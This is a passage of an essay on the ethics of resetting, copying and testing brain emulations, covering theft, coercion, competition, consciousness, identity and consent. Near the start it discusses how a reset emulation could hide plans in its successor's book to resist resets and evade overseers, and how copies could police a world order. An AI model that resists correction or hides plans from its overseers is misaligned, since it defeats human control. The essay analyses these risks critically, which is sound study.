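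He thinks some people would agree to this. Someone who cares about psychological similarity might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts dying for a country, if other copies could take up their projects. Their agreement would not settle whether it is acceptable to ask this of them.

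The thought experiment "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein" takes the idea to an extreme. Someone uploads an ethical and brilliant scientist, runs the upload very fast and asks it to make the world safe. After every subjective hour, the upload returns to its original state. It can leave its successor a virtual book or library, but nothing more complicated. The resets are supposed to prevent power, boredom and isolation from corrupting it, and an hour seems too short for a stable, thoughtful person's values to change much.

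But the successor has to read the book. At 250 words a minute, it can read 15,000 words in its hour, so if every version adds 500 words, the 31st will spend the whole hour reading. The operators could limit the book to 5,000 words, which would take 20 minutes to read, but then the upload could never know more than what the original scientist knew and what fits in those 5,000 words. They could also reset it once a week instead of once an hour, which would give it more time to work but also more time for its values to change.

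A version that decides it doesn't want to be reset could also use the book to leave its successors a plan for preventing it, and they might find its reasons convincing because they think alike. Without a book, its rebellion would end at the next reset. At 100 times human speed, the upload would go through 876,000 one-hour lives in a year. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning against the resets, the chance that at least one would do so is about 58 percent. Human overseers could check the book for such plans, but at 500 words per life the upload would write 1.2 million words a day, which would take one person 80 hours to read.

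Robin Hanson made a more practical objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He expects that a system allowing only brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. Copies adapt to the different jobs they do, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Resets would also prevent moral growth. Suppose someone in 1750 had saved the minds of a parliament whose members accepted slavery, and had restored them every morning since. Even if the members were persuaded each day that slavery was wrong, they would accept it again the next morning. Repeated resets would preserve the moral mistakes of any saved mind in the same way, including mistakes that nobody has yet recognised.

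Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially any that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They would rather leave room for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on its outcome. They also think that being able to modify minds could help people protect their higher ideals from corruption or momentary temptation. But restoring an earlier version of a mind erases the effects of any reflection since that version was saved, along with the effects of temptation.

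The operators could compromise by updating the saved state once a year. One copy would live through the year without resets, and they would adopt it as the new starting point only if it passed a review. The emulation would then drift again, but more slowly. If each update kept 97 percent of the previous state's values, about 22 percent of the original values would remain after 50 years.

### Snapshots in the wrong hands

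Thieves and dishonest owners could use the same snapshots against the mind. Bostrom and Shulman compare software piracy involving digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. Someone who steals the pianist's January snapshot can start it, question it about its secrets and force it to work.

Each snapshot that the operators keep for safety adds to the risk of theft. Suppose they save a version before each of 20 modifications and store every version at three sites, and that each of these 60 files has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 6 percent a year. The files' size gives some protection, since copying 2 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes more than 18 days, but an employee might walk out with the drives. The operators can encrypt the snapshots and divide the key among the trustees, but the snapshots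 become unusable if the trustees lose the key.

Someone who steals an emulation might torture it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes that torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original, though it suggests such cases could be rare. If the thief had a snapshot from before the torture, they could restore the emulation to that point afterwards, and it would have no memory of the torture to report.

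How common such crimes would be depends largely on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation seems comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Bostrom and Shulman argue that attackers might be tempted because they could hack or replace a population of digital minds, leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces, whereas massacring a human population destroys a country's production.

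### Owners who restore their workers

An owner could profit from restoring an emulated worker even when nothing is wrong with it. Shulman thinks that starting a rested copy for each short job and deleting it afterwards might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation devoted to a shared cause would accept this, but he expects that one concerned about its own survival would prefer to escape.

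An owner could also restore earlier versions of an emulation to keep it obedient. If the emulation starts to complain on Thursday, its owner can restore Wednesday's version, which doesn't remember complaining, being promised a pay rise in response, or learning that a colleague had the same complaint. An emulation that is always reset before it can compare one week with another would find it hard to notice that it was being exploited.

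Requiring consent would not solve this. Bostrom and Shulman hold that digital minds capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without it. But they don't think consent is always enough, because someone could engineer it, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. An owner could also offer a worker a bad contract, restore the worker from a snapshot after each refusal, and ask again. The worker would remember being asked only once. If it has a 10 percent chance of accepting each time, the chance that it accepts within 20 tries is 88 percent.

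To prevent this, someone outside the owner's control would have to log every restoration, and a refusal would have to bind the owner even after a restart. Enforcing such rules requires inspectors who can look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the visit to protect the owner's legitimate secrets.

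### Pressure to skip the tests

Owners and emulations who want to be careful might not be able to afford it. Shulman expects that if hardware is cheap, people will keep copying skilled emulations until the emulations' wages fall to the cost of running them. An emulation even slightly less productive than a competitor might then be unable to pay for its own computer.

Suppose a server costs 100 dollars a day and an unmodified emulation earns exactly that. A risky modification raises earnings to 105 dollars but leaves 3 percent of the modified copies insane and unable to work. The modified copies, including those that can't work, earn an average of about 102 dollars a day. Their owners can therefore offer 101 dollars a day for the server, which is more than the unmodified emulation can afford.

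Waiting for test results would also be costly. Shulman mentions economies that double in size every few weeks or less. At 100 times human speed, a trial that lasts two years for the emulation takes only 7.3 days, but an economy that doubles every two weeks grows by about 44 percent in that time. A firm that waits for the results may find that its rivals have already bought the hardware.

Snapshots could make this worse. An owner who can replace an insane worker from a file within the hour loses little by taking the risk. A change in the worker's values may not affect its earnings, so competition would not remove it. Shulman warns that competition could force nearly everyone to adopt a change that raises productivity, even if it also causes more insanity or alters values. In time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered utterly without value.

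The argument depends on how thin profit margins are. Owners with comfortable margins could afford to wait, and a bank might pay extra for an emulation with a proven record. A government could require tests, but Shulman points out that this would hold back its economy. Countries that skipped the tests might outgrow it, and it might drop the requirement to keep up.

### A world policed by copies

Shulman's remedy is a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order able to control such competition everywhere. He thinks resets could help rival powers build one. Suppose two countries each have a government staffed by copies of an emulation it trusts. They could sign a treaty on dangerous technology and enforce it with joint inspection teams that include copies from both sides. Every inspector could examine the incoming data and raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public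 to prevent secret codes. Regular resets would erase whatever else the inspectors had learned, so neither country need fear that they were spying for an attack. If such a system covered the whole world and banned untested modifications, nobody could gain an advantage by skipping the tests.

Shulman writes that the same copies might uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". There could be enough of them to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Dictators have sometimes fallen because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but a soldier who is reset to the same loyal state every morning has only a day to change sides. Bostrom and Shulman add that despots who are harder to overthrow have less need to consider anyone else's interests.

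Hanson doubts that shared values would spread so far. He observes that evolution and human organisations have achieved close agreement within brains and teams, but much less within nations or across the world. Finding and removing differences in values might be expensive, and even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply, and that emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement. At most, he expects emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than people do now. If he is right, both a permanent tyranny and the worldwide ban on untested changes are less likely. Property rights alone wouldn't create that ban, since, as he notes, farmers who owned their land were still often outcompeted by more efficient ones.

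Shulman recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations so that whatever they later build is more likely to be benevolent. Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous digital police and armies only under the joint control of several groups in society, with active measures against coups. If such forces were regularly reset to a saved state, these groups would also need joint control of that state, because otherwise whoever could replace it would command every copy made from it.

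## What is owed to test copies and discarded versions

If the pianist's emulation is conscious, so are its 300 test copies. Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, so testing on copies to protect one mind may harm hundreds of others. Restoring the January version may also wrong the March version, which has to stop running.

### Whether an emulation has experiences

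Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two main camps in *Mind Uploading*. Biological theorists think no nonbiological system can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so silicon could support it as well as neurons can. Bostrom and Shulman side with the functionalists and hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

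Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment. Tiny devices replace someone's neurons one at a time, and each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious. If the devices couldn't support consciousness, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean a single neuron made the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only black and white while sincerely describing colours. Chalmers finds both very implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would remain after every neuron had been replaced.

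The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, and it applies only to perfect duplicates, so it doesn't cover a modified copy. But people stay conscious after drugs, strokes and operations that change their brains much more than weakening the alarm synapses would. If the unmodified pianist is conscious, a copy with that edit almost certainly is too.

Drastic changes and badly built emulations are harder to judge. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her thoughts begin to resemble dreaming or psychosis only after the equivalent of several million years of processing, and before that it is unclear whether she can feel anything. Her behaviour wouldn't settle the matter because, as Hanson (1994) points out in *If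 Uploads Come First*, an upload acts like the original brain and so must act as if it feels. He expects uploads that are not quite good enough, such as those that regulate emotions badly, to go mad or attempt suicide.

In 2014 Sandberg proposed that, until we know more, researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. They would then owe an emulated mouse the same care as a living one, and a copy of the pianist the same protection as a human volunteer. Researchers lose some useful experiments if the rule is too cautious, but if they ignore it and emulations do have experiences, they may torture people without knowing it.

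Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion using probabilities. They think one can reasonably put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and that it is unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1 percent. Suppose a modification leaves 100 of the pianist's 300 test copies mentally ill for two years each, or 200 years of illness in all. At 50 percent, the expected harm is equivalent to 100 years of human illness. At 1 percent, it is still two years, which rises to 2,000 years if operators try 1,000 such modifications.

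Some researchers already treat simulations as free of such limits. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 supercomputer model of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose makers remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. That attitude is probably harmless with today's models, but it would be a bad one to bring to work on an emulated person.

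### Harming many copies to protect one mind

Suppose an edit has a 30 percent chance of making any given copy ill. If the operators apply it directly to the main version, they should expect 0.3 ill pianists, and they can restore the snapshot if it goes wrong. If they first test it on 300 copies, they should expect 90 ill pianists. On these figures, a full trial to benefit one pianist is very hard to justify if each copy matters as much as the main version. It is easier to justify if 10,000 emulations are waiting for the same edit, because about 3,000 of them would become ill without a test. But those emulations would be different minds, so a trial on copies of one pianist would reveal less about how the edit would affect them.

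The operators might try to compensate the copies with pleasant lives. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would erase the wrong even within a single life. They argue that it can't work between lives, just as someone who steals from one person can't make up for it by giving a generous present to a stranger. The main version's calm concerts therefore don't compensate the copy that broke down.

A test can also harm copies without making them ill. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which Emma's makers wrong her, and the pianist's trial could involve at least five of them. The operators would create copies for purposes not their own, deceive them with fake letters, watch them constantly, confine them to a test world and destroy them at the end. They would do all of this to the control copies too. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation might suffer in ways that no human can experience or imagine,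 and no test battery would include a question about such suffering.

Harm to 300 copies may not be 300 times as bad as harm to one. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is less sure. He imagines that someone scans the brain of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, and emulates it many times. Every emulation lives exactly the same good life and knows nothing of the others. Repeating her life might add no value, or it might add some but less than emulating different people would. Kent finds the second intuition hard to escape. He also argues that tiny differences between the emulations, such as a brief change in the shade of one spot in Alice's visual field, shouldn't matter much.

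Kent's example concerns happy lives, and many people who see little point in repeating a pleasure exactly would still object to repeating a torture. Even if identical lives count as one in both cases, operators would gain little, because 300 copies with identical lives provide only one observation, as the earlier calculation of failure rates showed. The trial becomes informative when the copies live different lives, but then the argument for counting them as one no longer applies.

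### Whether restoring an old version kills the new one

Suppose the operators stop the modified pianist and restart the version from before the edit, in one case an hour after the edit and in the other ten years after.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person and whoever comes later. Kent discusses Parfit's example of someone whose two brain hemispheres are put into different bodies, producing two people who each continue the original person's mental life. Parfit thought that if he divided this way, he would be neither of the resulting people, but he should still regard the division as "about as good as ordinary survival".

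This should reassure the pianist before the edit, since at least one later version will carry on its mental life. It should reassure the modified pianist less, because the restored one will inherit nothing that happened after the snapshot. After an hour that loss is small, since the two versions have almost the same memories, attachments and plans. After ten years they still share a childhood and a training in music, but the restored pianist knows nothing of the other's marriage, pupils or changes of mind. On a view like Parfit's, then, the longer the modified version has lived, the closer restoration comes to killing it.

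Other people think survival requires an unbroken physical process. Chalmers describes biological theorists of identity who require an intact brain or organism. No emulation has one, so the view must be adapted, perhaps to require that the same program keep running. Stopping the modified pianist would then kill it whether it had run for an hour or ten years, although it would lose more after ten years, and the restored pianist would be somebody else with a similar past. A strict form of this view also implies that an emulation dies whenever its operators pause it to save a snapshot. A milder form might treat a pause like a coma, from which the same person wakes. Bostrom and Shulman reject the strict form and think that even an emulation moved from one computer to another can get what it wants from survival.

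Chalmers is undecided about whether people survive uploading. He considers a case in which Dave's upload starts running while the biological Dave is still alive. It is natural to say that only the biological one is Dave, but then it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn the upload into Dave. But Chalmers also imagines replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. Dave doesn't seem to die in any particular month, so he seems to survive the whole process, and it is hard to say why a faster replacement should kill him. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once.

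One answer to the first argument is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Under this closest-continuer theory, the modified version is the pianist for as long as it runs. When the operators stop it, the restored version may become the pianist. This seems natural if the modified version ran for only an hour, because the two are so alike. If it ran for ten years, the restored version is still the closest continuer of the pianist who sat for the snapshot, but it is a poor continuer of the modified version that was just stopped. Chalmers notes that some people will object to any theory that makes someone's survival depend on what else exists.

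Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement suggests a different way to restore the pianist. The operators could leave the modified version running and change its synapses back a few at a time until its state matched the old snapshot exactly. No process would stop, and each stage would closely resemble the one before. Chalmers thinks people could survive a gradual overhaul of their minds if each stage kept reasonable psychological continuity with the last. By the same reasoning, the pianist would survive this one, with amnesia. Yet the final state would be identical to the one produced by loading the file. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken process should care a great deal which method the operators use, but a pianist who dreads forgetting its marriage would probably care much less, because restoring a ten-year-old snapshot erases the same decade either way.

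Hanson imagines an upload that could make a copy for a venture that might pay well but will probably fail. If it fails, the copy will have to give up hardware it can no longer afford. Many uploads would refuse to make the copy because they regard this loss as death. Others would mind it about as much as being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread because uploads who hold it can take more profitable risks, but its spread wouldn't show that it is right.

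Forgetting a party is a good comparison for losing an hour, but a poor one for losing ten years. A guest who forgets a party rarely loses the memory of anything as important as a marriage, and still has the same friends the next day. A version with ten years of its own experience can reasonably refuse to go back, even if it accepts that the restored pianist would be the same person. Most people would likewise object if a doctor offered to cure their careless spending by erasing a decade of memories.

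### What biostasis practitioners think

People who hope to return as emulations also disagree about survival. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people for possible revival, to fill in a questionnaire, and 22 did. In one question, they had to imagine being revived through the best possible whole brain emulation.

| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
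|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

73 percent at least leaned towards yes and 23 percent at least leaned towards no. The sample is small, and McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through a biostasis conference and their own professional networks, so it probably has a larger share of optimists than the public does. In a survey of cryonicists that they cite, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

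Philosophers are more evenly divided about a related case, in which a teletransporter destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent the view that the person dies. In a later survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35.2 percent called it survival and 40.1 percent called it death.

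None of these questions concerned restoring an earlier version, but McKenzie and colleagues describe a relevant dispute. Some supporters of emulation believe that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death, presumably even if it has run for only an hour. Others think that identity consists mainly in memories, and that deleting a branch may be acceptable in some circumstances as long as the memories persist. An ordinary restoration doesn't meet that condition, because the restored version lacks the memories of the one it replaces. The operators could perhaps meet it by saving the modified version before they stop it.

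Asking the emulations afterwards would not settle the matter. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would by definition be enthusiastic too. If the restored pianist insists that it is still the same person, this shows only that it has kept the pianist's opinions.

### Consent before and after copying

Suppose the pianist signs a consent form just before the snapshot, and the operators start 300 test copies and 300 control copies. All 600 wake up remembering that they signed, and at first they have the same reasons for agreeing. This is better than Emma's situation because the pianist already existed and could say no. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers can't obtain her consent to the process that first makes her able to consent.

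Even so, the pianist may have signed while imagining itself as the main version, which gets the benefit. Of the 601 pianists who will remember signing, 600 will be in the trial. The operators should ask whether the pianist would still agree if it knew it would wake up as a test copy. If it wouldn't, it is agreeing to put others through a trial it would not accept for itself.

Bradley and Saad note that consent at the start doesn't guarantee consent later, because the process changes the mind that gave it. They also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. A copy should be able to leave the trial, as a human volunteer can. It also needs somewhere to keep running, because a choice between staying and deletion is hardly free. If the sickest copies leave first, those that remain will make the edit look safer than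 it is. The operators can partly correct for this by counting departures among the trial's results. If 60 test copies and only 10 control copies ask to leave, something is probably wrong with the edit.

Consent should also be informed, but the trial works best when the copies can't tell which situations the operators have staged. The pianist could agree beforehand to some unspecified deceptions, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. Such an agreement seems to cover a fake letter from the bank, but probably not two years in which a copy wrongly believes that it is the main version and that its friends are real.

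An edit can also produce consent. If it makes the pianist more compliant, that may be why a test copy is willing to continue. Bostrom and Shulman think people should avoid making minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist, partly because their makers could have engineered that gladness.

The restored version has an interest in the decision too. If the operators restore the pianist from a ten-year-old snapshot, it will wake to find its savings spent, some of its friends dead and a spouse it doesn't know. They can't ask whether it wants this without starting it, and if it says no, they will have to either stop it again or keep it running against its wishes. It would be better to ask before taking the snapshot. The pianist might agree, for example, to be restored within a year, but not after that unless the modified version is in great distress.

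### Ways to lessen the harm

Researchers who experiment on animals have principles called the three Rs: replacing animals with other methods, reducing the number used, and refining procedures to make them less painful. Bostrom and Shulman mention the three Rs among existing protections for animals, and think that digital minds of comparable moral standing should ideally have protections similar to those animals ought to have. The three Rs would also suit test copies, though each of the methods below has drawbacks.

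A simple surrogate model of the pianist's brain could replace some copies by ruling out many bad edits before any copy experienced them. But it would probably miss some side-effects, as Shiu and colleagues' fly model missed some of the cell types that lift the proboscis, so it couldn't show that an edit is safe. Making the surrogate more accurate might also recreate the problem it was meant to avoid, because a model that predicted everything the pianist would feel might have to be so much like the pianist that it felt those things itself.

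Operators could also run part of the brain, such as the alarm circuits without most of the cortex. This would show whether the edit weakens the alarm signals. But those circuits can't read a letter from the bank, so the test wouldn't show how the edit affects the emulation's handling of money, its friendships or its wish to play. A partial brain might also feel something. Bradley and Saad mention researchers who think that organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, may become candidates for sentience in the near future.

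Short runs reduce both how much the copies suffer and how much each one loses when it ends. If 300 copies run for an hour each, they live through 12.5 days in total, compared with 600 years if each runs for two years. Each copy then loses about as much as someone who forgets a party. But an hour-long trial misses every side effect that takes longer than that to appear.

The operators can avoid most of that loss by starting with a few copies and lengthening the trial in stages. Suppose the edit makes 30 percent of copies psychotic within the hour. If the operators first try it on ten copies, the chance that all ten stay well is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. They would almost certainly notice the problem, and about three copies would fall ill instead of 90. If all ten stay well, the operators can try the edit on more copies for a day, then a month, then two years. The final stage is as informative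 as the original trial, though the result takes a little longer to arrive. Shulman expects most modifications to fail, so testing in stages could prevent a great deal of harm. It doesn't help with slow side-effects, because some copies must live long enough to develop them.

Refinement could mean switching off a copy's ability to suffer. Bradley and Saad consider monitoring an emulation for brain states that correspond to pain in humans and preventing those states. They warn that a heavily altered brain may enter states that no human brain has been in, and nobody knows how to recognize pain in them. Disabling the pain system from the start would probably impair the emulation's ability to function. It would also spoil many tests. If an emulated pianist can't feel distress, testers can't learn whether weakening its alarm synapses makes losing money less distressing. It might be better to use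 monitoring to pause any copy whose distress passes a limit, and to count the pause as a bad outcome.

Pausing copies at the end of the trial instead of deleting them doesn't affect test quality, because the operators already have their results. At 2 petabytes each, the final states of 600 copies would fill 1,200 petabytes. But a copy that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys such backups. They also argue that saving backups reduces the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation.

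For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the full state of each instance when it ends, so that people might later revive it and give it a better existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. Where full storage is too expensive, they would keep the starting state, random seeds and inputs, from which someone could recalculate the final state exactly. The pianist's copies start from a few shared snapshots, so storing only these records would save nearly all the space. But recalculating the final state of a copy that broke down means running its two years again, including the breakdown. If two runs produce twice as much experience, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, this would repeat the harm before anyone could revive the copy. Operators should therefore store the full final state of failed copies.

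Repairing a failed copy would mean modifying it again, and the obvious way to test the repair is on more copies of the same sick mind. The operators could instead wait until they had learned from other cases how to undo the damage. Removing the edit might not be enough, since the copy's brain would have spent two years adapting to it. Restoring the copy from the original snapshot would certainly remove the illness, but it would also erase everything that distinguished the copy from 599 others.

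Healthy copies could go on living. Running 600 pianists at human speed, at 10¹⁸ FLOPS each, would take about six clusters like Colossus indefinitely. At a hundredth of that speed, they would need only 6 percent of one cluster, but they could hardly talk to anyone outside. They would also need an income and an agreement with the main version about who owns property such as the piano.

A promise of continued life might even improve the trial, because a copy that believes the operators will look after it whatever the result has less reason to hide problems from them.
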